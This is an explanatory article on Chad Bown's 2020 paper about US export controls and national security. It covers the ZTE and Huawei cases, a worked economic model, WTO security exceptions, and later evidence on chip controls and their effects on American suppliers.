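# Chad Bown's 2020 paper on US export controls and national security

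## What did Bown warn of in 2020?

*Export Controls: America's Other National Security Threat* (2020) is a paper by the trade economist Chad P. Bown about US rules meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers who could threaten national security. Bown wrote it in the spring of 2020, when the first Trump administration had spent nearly two years in a tariff war with China and had begun to restrict exports as well. He accepts that limiting exports can be the best available answer to a real security threat. But he warns that limits that are badly designed, or that no other supplier country matches, could fail to protect national security while costing American firms business and straining relations with allies.

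Bown is a senior fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a research institute in Washington. Bown's *Curriculum Vita* (2026) lists a 1999 doctorate from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, a professorship at Brandeis University, a post at the White House Council of Economic Advisers in 2010–11 and several years at the World Bank before the move to Peterson in 2016. Bown took leave from January 2024 to January 2025 to serve as chief economist of the US State Department, then returned. Nearly all of Bown's journal articles before 2020 deal with import tariffs and disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which oversees the rules of world trade. Bown draws on that background in the 2020 paper, treating an export control as a trade policy that helps some industries and hurts others, at home and abroad.

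### The basic terms

An export control is a rule that forbids a sale abroad or requires a government licence for it. Governments mostly work from control lists. In *Trading Emerging Technologies*, Jones (2021) explains that these lists name the items that need permission and set technical thresholds for them. He adds that most countries with such lists also have "catch-all" rules for unlisted goods headed for a military use or a weapons programme. A licence requirement is milder than a ban, but the exporter must still apply and may be refused.

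Much of the argument concerns dual-use technology, meaning products or techniques with both civilian and military uses. Artificial intelligence is harder to classify than tanks or missiles. Bown notes that by 2020 banks were using it to detect fraud, Netflix was using it to recommend films, and carmakers were building it into self-driving vehicles. The dual-use category has also been growing, which Svetlicinii and Su (2024), in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, attribute partly to armed forces drawing more of their technology from civilian industry and partly to governments now treating economic and technological strength as a matter of security.

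The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the country's dual-use rules. Bown refers repeatedly to two of its instruments, the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule. American companies need a licence to sell controlled goods to foreign organisations on the Entity List. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, so a factory in Taiwan can be subject to US decisions.

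An export control is unilateral when one country applies it while other suppliers remain free to sell, and multilateral when the main supplying countries agree to apply it together. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary body that keeps shared control lists, has been the main forum for such agreement on conventional arms and dual-use goods since the mid-1990s. According to Svetlicinii and Su, American lists cover around 2,800 items, about 1,000 more than the international regimes do.

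### The events behind the paper

In March 2018 the administration placed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, arguing that imports of these metals threatened national security. The tariffs hit nearly $50 billion of trade, and Bown points out that most of it came from Canada, Japan, South Korea and NATO allies in Western Europe. The administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods in July. Over the same months it was also changing export policy, with much less publicity. The first targets were ZTE and Huawei, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment.

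In March 2017, ZTE agreed to plead guilty to breaking US sanctions on Iran and North Korea, pay a fine and change some internal practices. The investigation had begun under Obama, and the settlement looked routine. Then, on 15 April 2018, the US government accused ZTE of violating the terms and issued a denial order, which would have cut the company off from the American chips and software in its products. President Trump overruled the Commerce Department in a tweet on 13 May, announcing that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business. One reason he gave was "Too many jobs in China lost." The department then had to negotiate a settlement that would restore ZTE's access.

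Bown thought the president did damage by using an export control case as a bargaining chip in trade talks. Officials and lawyers normally decide such cases on their facts. Mixing the two processes gave people a reason to doubt that the next American control would respond to a real danger.

In May 2019, BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, and in August it added dozens of the company's affiliates. The government alleged that Huawei had conspired to provide prohibited financial services to Iran and had obstructed justice. Suppliers now needed a licence to sell Huawei any product already subject to US export controls.

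Both cases affected American companies. Shares in Qualcomm and Acacia Communications fell when investors learned that ZTE might have to stop buying from them, and Google stood to lose if Huawei switched its phones from Android to another operating system. The cases also alerted Beijing to how much Chinese companies depended on American parts. Bown suggested that one unintended result might be a more aggressive Chinese industrial policy, with still more state money for domestic chipmakers.

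Until then, the controls had targeted particular firms accused of breaking the law. The rule that the administration announced on 6 January 2020 applied instead to a product. Companies would need a licence to sell certain AI software for analysing satellite images to any country except Canada. Bown acknowledged that the rule was narrow. But BIS was also reviewing AI under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 law that gave the government permanent authority over dual-use exports, and software firms could not tell whether more controls would follow.

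US policy remained unclear over the next few weeks. On 16 February the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration was thinking of blocking sales of jet engines for Chinese civil aircraft, which would have hurt General Electric. A day later it reported a plan to stop foreign chipmakers from using American equipment to make chips for China. That plan threatened hundreds of millions of dollars of American sales to customers such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. On 18 February Trump appeared to dismiss both ideas. "I want China to buy our jet engines, the best in the World," he tweeted, and he complained about officials who always used national security as an excuse. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, applauded his comments. By late March reporters were hearing that the chip equipment plan was going ahead after all, through a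 change to the foreign direct product rule aimed at Huawei's suppliers.

Of the measures discussed in those three months, only the one on imagery software was a rule when Bown wrote. The rest were proposals reported in the press, and Bown calls US export policy "still a work in progress." The episode is good evidence that companies could not predict what they would be allowed to sell, but much weaker evidence of what the controls would do once in force. On that question, Bown had to rely on economic theory, Cold War precedent and an industry-commissioned forecast.

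### The thesis and the title

Bown warns that if the United States fails to balance security against commercial cost, its export controls will be ineffective against the threats they target, costly to its economy and harmful to its trade and diplomatic relations. His central claim is that restricting exports of a technology can be the "first-best" policy, economists' term for one that addresses a problem at its source, when selling it abroad creates a genuine security threat. Without such a threat, the same restriction can work as a beggar-thy-neighbour policy, which benefits one country at the expense of others, who may well be allies. Bown uses a simple model of a large exporting country to show how this happens.

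The "other" threat in the title is the one said to come from exports, when an adversary buys something that adds to its military strength. The abstract contrasts it with the threat said to come from imports, which the administration had used to justify its steel tariffs. Bown writes in the conclusion that "Exports pose a distinct national security threat than imports." Without the abstract, the title is easy to misread as calling export controls themselves the threat, and Bown does think that poorly made controls can leave real dangers unanswered. He means the phrase seriously. He regards the steel tariffs as an abuse of the security argument, but accepts that the danger from exports can be real.

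Bown writes about how to design and implement export controls, and does not argue against them. He leaves it to others to say which technologies are dangerous and what America's security interests are. He comes closest to a rule for choosing what to control when he writes, "If everything is about national security, nothing is about national security." His point is about setting priorities, because intelligence and enforcement staff are scarce.

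Bown does not judge how dangerous a given sale would be, so his argument cannot establish whether a particular control is worth its cost. A reader who considers Chinese access to advanced chips a grave threat could accept every economic point in the paper and still want the controls. But the argument can help identify when a control is likely to miss its aim, however important that aim is.

Bown sets out three risks:

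- Controls that are too broad would cost American companies foreign sales and push research, development and production to other countries.
- Uncertainty about future controls could lead companies to put off investment and research before any new rule appeared.
- Controls that the United States applied alone would fail even against the most serious threats, because a buyer could get comparable technology from another supplier.

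The last of these connects the economics to diplomacy. If a control works only when other suppliers join it, Washington needs allied governments to believe that the threat is real, and the steel tariffs had given them grounds for suspicion. Much of the paper is therefore about institutions: COCOM, the informal Cold War committee in which US allies agreed on limits to exports to communist countries; the Wassenaar Arrangement that followed it; and the WTO, where a government can bring a complaint about another's export restriction.

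### Publication and reception

The Centre for Economic Policy Research, a London-based network of economists, received the paper on 29 April 2020 and published it as a discussion paper on 10 May. The Peterson Institute issued it the same month as Working Paper 20-8. The final version appeared in the spring 2020 issue of the *Duke Journal of Comparative and International Law* (volume 30, pages 283 to 308). The paper's account of US policy therefore stops in early 2020, before most of the controls on advanced chips that later brought the subject wide attention.

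Few economists have cited the paper. RePEc, a large bibliographic database for economics, lists only two distinct works that do. One is Iryna Bogdanova's 2023 study of China's export restrictions and WTO law. It draws on Bown's side point that China's limits on raw material exports gave its manufacturers cheap inputs and an unfair advantage over foreign competitors, rather than on his main subject, American policy on dual-use technology. The other is *International Sourcing, Complementary Inputs, and the Structure of Trade Agreements* (2022), by Richard Chisik and Sara Rohany Tabatabai, whose references are mostly on the theory of trade agreements. EconPapers, a sister site, shows three citations, apparently because Chisik and Rohany Tabatabai's work exists in two versions.

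Bown's later paper, *How the United States marched the semiconductor industry into its trade war* (2020), has been cited much more, with 20 citations on the same site. Peterson published it that December. It follows a single industry and explains how American officials used small, specialised suppliers of software and equipment to put pressure on Huawei. Readers who wanted a source on the chip controls had an obvious reason to prefer it to the broader paper from May.

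RePEc is a poor guide to law and policy writing, so these counts understate the readership of an article in a law journal. Still, the available evidence suggests that the 2020 paper had a modest reception, with little sign of a large following in policy circles either. In December 2020 Rasser (2020), writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States should use export controls more sparingly and more strategically. The commentary covers much of the same ground as Bown's paper, including harm to American industry and the spur to Chinese self-sufficiency, but its endnotes do not mention Bown. One omission seven months after publication proves little, though it does suggest that the worry was already widely shared. In 2021 Jones, a specialist in export controls at the Stimson Center, asked whether Washington wanted to keep weapons from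 dangerous actors or to hold a monopoly on certain technologies, and thought recent policy pointed towards the monopoly.

Bown developed the paper's ideas in later work. *The Return of Export Controls* (2023), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, repeats the warning about acting alone and compares two new cases. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, 37 other governments joined the United States in limiting high-tech exports to Russia, but the Biden administration acted alone that October when it banned certain exports of chips and chipmaking machinery to China. *How export restrictions threaten economic security* (2025) examines countries subject to export restrictions, which are using industrial policy to move supply chains out of reach of other governments' controls. Bown argues that countries hoping to cooperate on economic security will also have to accept new limits on the export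 restrictions they impose on one another.

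## When does an export control serve security, and when does it take from allies?

Bown separates protective export controls from beggar-thy-neighbour ones using a model of American companies that make equipment for producing semiconductors. These companies sell to American chipmakers and to foreign ones, such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and compete with equipment makers in Japan and South Korea. The United States is a "large" supplier, which means the world price rises when it exports less.

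### With a threat and without one

Suppose first that the threat is real. Making and using the equipment in the United States harms nobody, but exporting it imposes a security cost on the United States and other countries. The buyer and seller ignore this cost, which is an externality like cross-border pollution. By a standard argument associated with the economist Arthur Pigou, limiting exports is the first-best policy. If the harm is large enough, the best limit is a complete ban.

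Now suppose there is no threat. A limit on exports keeps more equipment at home, so American chipmakers can get it more easily and pay less. American equipment makers lose more than the chipmakers gain. Abroad, TSMC and other buyers pay more, and their losses exceed the extra profits of Japanese and South Korean equipment makers. A government might still impose the limit if it cared more about its chipmakers than about their suppliers.

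Controls that serve security are harder to distinguish from those that take from allies when the feared harm is the growth of a foreign industry. Bown expects supporters of controls on China to argue that access to the technology lets Chinese industry develop, and that this development is the threat. If so, the control is meant to cause the foreign buyer's loss, and an outsider cannot infer the motive from the economic effects.

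### A worked example

Bown gives no numbers, so this example is an illustration and not his own. At a price of P per machine, American makers supply 2P machines and American chipmakers buy 30 − P. Foreign makers supply P and foreign chipmakers buy 70 − P. Under free trade, total supply equals total demand when 3P = 100 − 2P, so the price is 20. American makers produce 40 machines, sell 10 at home and export 30.

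A ban splits the market in two. The American price falls to 10 and the foreign price rises to 35. The table compares the ban with two milder restrictions, showing gains and losses relative to free trade. These are based on the difference between what a machine is worth to buyers and what they pay, and for makers, on the difference between the price and the cost of production.

| | Ban | Export tax of 5 | Licensing cost of 5 |
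|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Price in the US | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Price abroad | 35 | 23 | 23 |
| US exports | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| US makers | −300 | −76 | −76 |
| US buyers | +150 | +22 | +22 |
| US tax revenue | 0 | +120 | 0 |
| **US total** | **−150** | **+66** | **−54** |
| Foreign buyers | −637.5 | −145.5 | −145.5 |
| Foreign makers | +412.5 | +64.5 | +64.5 |
| **Foreign total** | **−225** | **−81** | **−81** |
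| **World total** | **−375** | **−15** | **−135** |

Before counting any security benefit, the ban costs the world 375. It stops 30 exports, so it beats free trade if each exported machine does more than 12.5 of harm, but it is the best policy only if that harm is at least 25. The first machine exported is worth 35 to a foreign buyer and 10 at home, a gain of 25 from trade, and each further machine brings a smaller gain. The best policy allows every sale whose gain exceeds the harm. If the harm were 15 a machine, that policy would allow 12 exports and stop 18, leaving the world 135 better off than under free trade, compared with 75 under a ban.

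Allies can have a fair complaint even when the threat is genuine. The ban costs the United States 150, or 5 for each export it stops. Suppose each exported machine would do 8 of harm, all of it to Americans. The ban would then prevent 240 of harm, leaving the United States better off, but the world as a whole would lose 375 to prevent that harm.

These thresholds also apply only if foreign machines, unlike American ones, are not dangerous. At the higher price, foreign makers raise their output from 20 machines to 35, which replaces half of the lost imports. If their machines are just as dangerous, the ban reduces the number of machines that foreign buyers get by only 15, and it is better than free trade only if the harm exceeds 25 per machine.

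With an export tax of 5 a machine, the United States gains 66, because foreign buyers pay part of the tax through a higher price. Other countries lose 81. The American gain peaks at a tax of about 9.4, and a tax above 18.75 makes the country worse off than free trade. If licensing costs of 5 a machine replace the tax, prices and exports stay the same, but the money is spent on paperwork instead of going to the Treasury. The United States then loses 54, and other countries still lose 81.

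Bown notes in his footnotes that the US Constitution forbids export taxes and that bans and licences raise no revenue. Ordinary export controls therefore generally leave the exporting country worse off too, which weakens the charge that they are beggar-thy-neighbour policies. Without a security threat, a government would need some other motive to impose them. It might favour its chipmakers for political reasons, but in the example it would have to value their gains at more than twice the equipment makers' losses to want a ban.

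The other motive is learning by doing, where a company's average costs fall as it produces more. Cheaper equipment lets American chipmakers expand and gain experience, while TSMC pays more for its machines and produces less, so its costs rise. The restriction could then give the American industry an advantage it would not otherwise have had. Bown does not estimate the size of this effect. He offers it as a reason a government might be tempted to restrict exports, but this is not evidence that any particular control had this purpose.

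Governments use export restrictions to help their own industries. Indonesia taxed palm oil exports and Argentina taxed soybean exports, which made these raw materials cheaper for their biodiesel producers. The European Union responded with duties on their biodiesel. China supplied 97 percent of the world's rare earth elements when Japan, the United States and the European Union challenged its export limits in 2012.

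### Why allies cannot simply check

An ally that knew the size of the threat could tell a protective control from a self-serving one, but Bown gives two reasons why it may not know. Nobody may be able to foresee every harmful use of a technology at the time of sale, and a government may have to withhold its evidence to protect an intelligence source. Honest and opportunistic governments therefore both ask their allies to trust them. Bown adds that past abuse, such as the 2018 steel tariffs, makes the problem worse.

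Mistrust can spread through retaliation. When one country limits its exports and pushes costs onto its partners, they may respond with limits of their own. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country may be acting sensibly given what the others do, yet all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Bown concludes that governments need one kind of agreement to apply justified controls together and another to refrain from controls where no threat exists.

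### What the WTO rules allow

The second kind of agreement exists in part. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war treaty on which the WTO was built, discourages export quotas and bans. The GATT mostly allows export taxes if a country treats all members alike. Few governments have promised to cap these taxes, the main exception being China, which did so when it joined the WTO in 2001. Treating taxes more leniently makes some economic sense, since in the worked example a tax of 5 costs the world far less than a ban. But a tax is also the form of restriction most likely to enrich a large exporter at other countries' expense.

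Article XXI, the security exception, lets a government take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include trade in arms, trade in goods to supply a military establishment, and war or another "emergency in international relations."

Bown thought that a ruling on this exception would hurt the WTO either way. If the WTO struck down a security measure, it would face accusations of violating a member's sovereignty. If it upheld the measure, governments could invoke security for almost anything and the basic rules would lose their force. He argued that governments understood this and were reluctant to impose such measures, challenge them or defend them on security grounds.

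Since 2019, WTO panels, which hear disputes in the first instance, have tried to avoid both of these outcomes. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, traces the change to Ukraine's complaint about Russian limits on goods in transit. The panel left Russia largely free to judge its own security needs, as long as it acted in good faith, but decided for itself whether a war or emergency existed. It found that one did and ruled for Russia.

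The United States lost under a similar approach in December 2022, when panels ruled on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey about its steel and aluminium tariffs. The panels found that the tariffs broke GATT rules and that the United States had not shown an emergency in international relations. So panels can accept one security defence and reject another, which makes the dilemma less stark than Bown feared.

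They have not persuaded the US government, which maintains that no legal criteria exist for judging a country's security interests. It has also kept using Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the law behind the steel tariffs. By March 2026 President Trump had used it for tariffs on cars, copper, timber and trucks as well, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

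Japan and South Korea settled their dispute through diplomacy, without a WTO ruling, and the question of Japan's motive went unanswered. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for sales to South Korea of three chemicals used in making chips and displays. South Korea called this retaliation in a quarrel over wartime mistreatment and complained to the WTO that September. The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Lifts Export Restrictions on 3 Semiconductor Material Items This Week* reports that Japan eased the licensing and South Korea withdrew its complaint in March 2023, after President Yoon Suk-yeol visited Japan. Jaffe cites research by Ryo Makioka and Hongyong Zhang, who found that the controls sharply cut trade in the chemicals between the two countries, while both traded more with the United States.

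China's complaint about American chip controls could lead to a ruling on the main question, but it has moved slowly. Beijing requested consultations in December 2022, two months after the Biden administration imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips. Taiwan asked to join the talks in January 2023, citing its 26 percent share of global semiconductor revenue, according to a reply from the Office of the US Trade Representative. The case had not gone to a panel when Jaffe published his article in 2026.

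Much like Bown's suspicious ally, China alleges that Washington uses security as a cover for keeping its technological lead. It quotes the policy statement of ECRA, the 2018 export control law, on American "leadership" in science and manufacturing. The United States replies that the WTO cannot review the matter. Jaffe considers the case close. He thinks the United States would struggle to prove an emergency and would do better to argue that the chips supply a military establishment, citing reports that the Chinese military had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. No panel has yet ruled on that part of Article XXI.

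### Controls as bargaining chips

Recent American policy has given allies more reason to question its motives. Trump reversed the penalty on ZTE during trade talks in 2018, and such bargaining became more systematic in his second term. In September 2025 the administration extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations. It then agreed to suspend this "Affiliates Rule" for a year in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

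China did the same with its own controls. It extended a suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027 (Wang, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*). It also gave 16 American organisations another two months' relief from a ban on dual-use exports, a decision its commerce ministry linked to the latest round of trade talks (Xinhua, 2026, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*).

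The Affiliates Rule may still have had a security purpose, even though Washington bargained with it. The minerals have military uses, and a government might reasonably give up one protection to secure another. But an ally that had tightened its own rules to match the American one would have been enforcing a control that Washington had offered to trade.

Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet US limits on sales to China, is a more ambiguous case. The administration halted sales of it to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The reversal shows that the policy was unstable, but the timing alone does not show that the chips were part of a bargain.

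### The 25 percent charge

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, then its second-best AI chip, to China in return for a 25 percent payment to the US government. BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026. Its default had been to deny such licences, but it now reviews applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. Most come from Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing, and a separate proclamation under Section 232 puts a 25 percent tariff on them when they arrive.

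The Constitution says, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State," and the Supreme Court has held that this ban also covers taxes that directly burden exportation. Whether the charge breaks this rule depends on how a court would classify it, and the Congressional Research Service gives arguments on both sides. The charge looks less like an export tax because the government collects it on imports, American-made chips would be exempt, and it might apply to some chips for domestic use. It looks more like one because the proclamation exempts so many domestic uses that perhaps only re-exported chips will be charged, and those chips would probably not enter the country at all without the testing requirement.

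Another obstacle is that ECRA forbids any fee "in connection with" an export licence application. No court appears to have interpreted that phrase. A legal challenge may not come soon, because the companies with the most obvious standing to sue could lose their licences if they won.

The administration presents the tariff as a response to American dependence on foreign chips. The Commerce Department found in an investigation that domestic production could not meet the country's demand and defence needs. According to The National Law Review, the president stressed that the duty should apply when imports do not help build up the American technology supply chain. The official purpose of the testing is to ensure the chips stay within the permitted technical limits.

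The testing has a clear security rationale. The tariff is harder to justify on the grounds given, because chips that enter the United States only for testing do not make the country more dependent on foreign suppliers. The tariff resembles the export tax in the worked example. Pigou's logic could support such a tax if exports did some harm, but too little to warrant a ban. The rate would then have to reflect that harm, and none of the stated reasons connects the 25 percent rate to the danger of China having the chips.

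The Information's article *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* adds to the doubts about motive. Three unnamed sources told the publication that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

Still, the charge takes little directly from allies, since Nvidia and its Chinese customers bear most of its cost. It also did not secure lasting trade. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave no reason, but Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology.

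A rule from November 2026 comes closer to what Bown describes as favouring buyers at home. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the risk of diversion to China. American companies may be easier to supervise, and exporters must report the excluded sales. Even so, an American cloud company can now equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. BIS's stated aims also leave its motive unclear, because it said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted both to protect security and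 to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology.

By 2025 governments feared losing access to critical minerals, chips and medical supplies as well as foreign energy. That fear prompted Bown's call that year for countries to limit the export restrictions they use against one another.

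## What does it cost American firms when the United States acts alone?

American companies lose the sales that an export control forbids, whether or not allies join in. If the United States acts alone, they face a second loss, because a foreign competitor can take the order and spend the proceeds on developing better products. Bown gives jet engines and chipmaking equipment as examples.

### Jet engines and chipmaking tools

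If Washington stopped General Electric (GE) from selling engines for Chinese civil aircraft, as it was reportedly considering in February 2020, the British engine maker Rolls-Royce could sell to China instead. The control would then do little for American security, and GE would lose business to a rival. To prevent this, BIS would have to persuade the British government to refuse licences too. Britain would have little commercial reason to agree, since Rolls-Royce stood to gain.

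The example leaves out how long substitution takes. Manufacturers design aircraft around particular engines and must have any new combination certified as safe, so Rolls-Royce could not quickly fill GE's orders for an existing model. A unilateral control might delay a Chinese aircraft programme for years, and GE might still lose its place on the next one.

Bown's other case is more complicated because Washington wanted to stop a foreign company's sales. The 2019 restrictions on Huawei mainly covered goods shipped from the United States, but even American chip designers have many of their chips made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule could apply to those chips even if they never passed through the United States.

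In May 2020 BIS changed the rule to target Huawei. Chipmakers using American equipment then needed a US licence to fill new orders from Huawei or its design arm, HiSilicon. They had until 14 September to ship existing orders, according to Caixin Global's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under US Sanctions* (2020).

Just before the change, Bown called the plan a bet on what companies like TSMC would do. TSMC could keep buying American equipment and stop supplying Huawei, or keep supplying Huawei and buy its equipment from Japan, South Korea or elsewhere. The second option would work only if those tools could replace the American ones and the Japanese and South Korean governments let their companies sell them.

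TSMC chose the American equipment. Che reports in *TSMC keeps mum over Huawei licence amid rising demand* that TSMC took no new Huawei orders after 15 May and shipped nothing to Huawei after 15 September. In TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), executives still forecast revenue growth above 20 percent that year, even after allowing for the new rule, and raised planned capital spending to between $16 billion and $17 billion. They expected demand for 5G phones and high-performance computing to fill the factories' capacity.

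The bet therefore succeeded in the short run. But strong demand from other customers made Huawei easier to give up, so the episode is weak evidence of what a chipmaker would do in a slump. The rule also gave chipmakers a reason to rely less on American tools. Bown (2021) observed in *The Missing Chips*, an article for *Foreign Affairs*, that Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands had suddenly become much more attractive suppliers.

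In the same article, Bown called the 2019 controls on Huawei "lose-lose." Huawei could replace the American chips in its 5G equipment with Japanese, South Korean, Taiwanese or European ones, so American companies lost sales and the security threat remained. The controls also discouraged chipmakers from investing in the United States, where they would face limits that no other country applied.

Bown was less certain about the combined effect of the 2019 and 2020 controls. He wrote that they might eventually hurt Huawei's 5G business enough to protect American security, but that it was too early to say. Meanwhile, the Chinese government had increased its subsidies to chipmakers, and nervous Chinese buyers had hoarded chips during a global shortage.

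### The cycle the chip industry feared

Bown relied on a March 2020 study by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) for an estimate of what unilateral controls could cost. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members wanted to keep selling to China, commissioned the study. BCG took full responsibility for the analysis.

American chip companies spent 17 to 20 percent of their revenue on research, and about 22 percent of that revenue came from Chinese device makers. Varas and Varadarajan (2020) argued in *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* that losing Chinese sales would force companies to cut research. Their next chips would then be less competitive, so they would lose customers in other countries too and have to cut research again.

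Varas and Varadarajan modelled two scenarios, one in which the existing Entity List restrictions stayed in place and one in which the United States banned all chip sales to Chinese customers.

| | 2018 | Existing restrictions stay | Complete ban |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| US share of world chip sales | 48% | 40% | 30% |
| US chip revenue | $226bn | $190bn | $143bn |
| US chip research spending | $40bn | $30–35bn | $16–28bn |

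They expected most of the damage in the first scenario to come within two or three years. Under a complete ban, they thought South Korea would soon overtake the United States as the largest chip supplier and China might lead in the long run.

These results depend on how easily Chinese buyers could switch. The model divides the chip market into 32 product lines. It assumes that buyers would replace 50 to 100 percent of their American chips wherever a non-American supplier already had at least 10 percent of the world market. Such suppliers existed for 73 percent of Chinese demand.

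In the first scenario, the Entity List directly accounts for only about $8 billion of the $36 billion in lost revenue. Another $19 billion or so is lost because unlisted Chinese companies switch suppliers in case Washington restricts them next. Most of the rest results from the cuts in research. The forecast therefore depends largely on how much Chinese companies fear future controls, which is much harder to predict than the effect of a ban on named customers.

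Varas and Varadarajan also assumed that Asian and European chipmakers could keep using American tools to supply China. Two months later, the change to the foreign direct product rule made that assumption wrong for Huawei.

The industry did not decline as the study predicted. By 2024 American companies had revenue of $318 billion and 50.4 percent of world chip sales, according to *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Those totals are strong evidence against the prediction that the 2019 restrictions would by themselves start a downward cycle, but they do not show that the controls were harmless, because a boom in AI chips could have hidden large losses.

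In a new forecast, Long estimates that a complete break with China would cost American chip companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year and reduce their research spending by about $14 billion, or 24 percent. South Korean companies would gain the most, about $21 billion. Long assumes that Washington would not use the foreign direct product rule, so foreign suppliers could freely take over American sales. Long also assumes that companies would keep spending the same share of their revenue on research, so the research figure is not evidence that they would.

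In Long's milder scenario, based on the Entity List, American companies lose $7.7 billion, or about 2.4 percent of revenue. Varas and Varadarajan's BCG study put the loss from Entity List restrictions at 16 percent. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about customers. Long assumes American companies lose a tenth of their Chinese revenue, while Varas and Varadarajan assume they lose more than half.

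### The cost of not knowing

To support his warning about uncertainty, Bown cites the economists Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão, who found in a variety of settings that uncertainty about import tariffs can reduce investment, production and exports. A common explanation is that a company cannot recover the money it spends to enter a market, so it may be better off waiting until the rules are clear. Bown infers that doubt about export controls could have the same effect. He offers little direct evidence, though he mentions a press report that fear of AI controls was affecting joint ventures between American and Chinese self-driving car startups, as well as their funding.

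The basic reasoning applies to export controls. A chip designer spends heavily on research before it sells anything, and a ban can remove all the revenue from a market, while a tariff often removes only part of it. But economists can't use the tariff studies to estimate how large the effect would be. They can look up the tariff rate an exporter might face, but nobody publishes the odds that BIS will restrict a particular chip. Instead of waiting, companies could also move work abroad or spend more on research to win customers elsewhere.

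Policy has become even harder to predict since Bown wrote. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to cut off access to the latest models from Anthropic, an American AI company, and restored it 18 days later. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) explains that the order covered foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, so Anthropic effectively had to switch the models off for everyone. A company planning its research now has to consider that a control might stop its sales at home too.

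### What happened to American suppliers

The most detailed evidence on American companies comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They matched Chinese organisations on BIS's restriction lists with records of their suppliers. They compared the American suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

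When BIS listed a customer, the supplier's shares fell by about 2.5 percent more than expected from market movements. Suppliers lost an average of $857 million in market value, and $130 billion in total. The stock analysis covers 156 suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022.

Market value reflects what investors expect, so some of the fall may come from fear of further controls or Chinese retaliation. But the companies' revenue, profitability and employment also fell relative to those of similar companies, and banks tightened their lending. Capital spending did not fall significantly, so there is little evidence that companies put off long-term investment.

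In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not replace the customers they lost with new ones at home or in friendly countries. They also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. Counting only unlisted customers, suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships than comparable companies did and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones with Chinese buyers. This is some of the best evidence for Bown's point about uncertainty, although another possible explanation is that suppliers feared being held liable if an unlisted customer resold their goods to a listed one.

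Because these lists were American, suppliers from other countries were often free to keep selling to the Chinese customers on them. Revenue rose at the non-American companies that supplied those customers, as expected from Bown's argument. The listed customers also found new suppliers within China, which an agreement between the United States and its allies would not have prevented.

Trade data show a similar pattern for equipment. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) used monthly export figures from January 2017 to August 2024. They examined four rounds of US controls that applied to all Chinese buyers of certain products, rather than to named companies. American chip exports to China fell by 21 percent, about as much as they would have under an export tax of 4 to 7 percent. Other countries' exports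 of chipmaking equipment to China rose by an average of 66 percent, or about $11.5 billion a year. Exports from the European Union rose by 139 percent and those from Japan by 65 percent.

But Bonnet and colleagues found no significant fall in American equipment exports. The foreign companies may have gained mostly from a growing Chinese market, with American companies missing out on some of that growth. The study's method cannot fully separate the effect of the controls from the surge in Chinese demand for equipment as China expanded its chip industry. Japan and the Netherlands also added their own equipment controls in 2023, so the later figures cover a period when the United States was not acting alone.

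Taiwan was the exception, as its exports of chips and equipment to China fell. This fits TSMC's decision to follow American rules. Foreign suppliers were evidently less able or willing to replace American sales when they depended on the United States.

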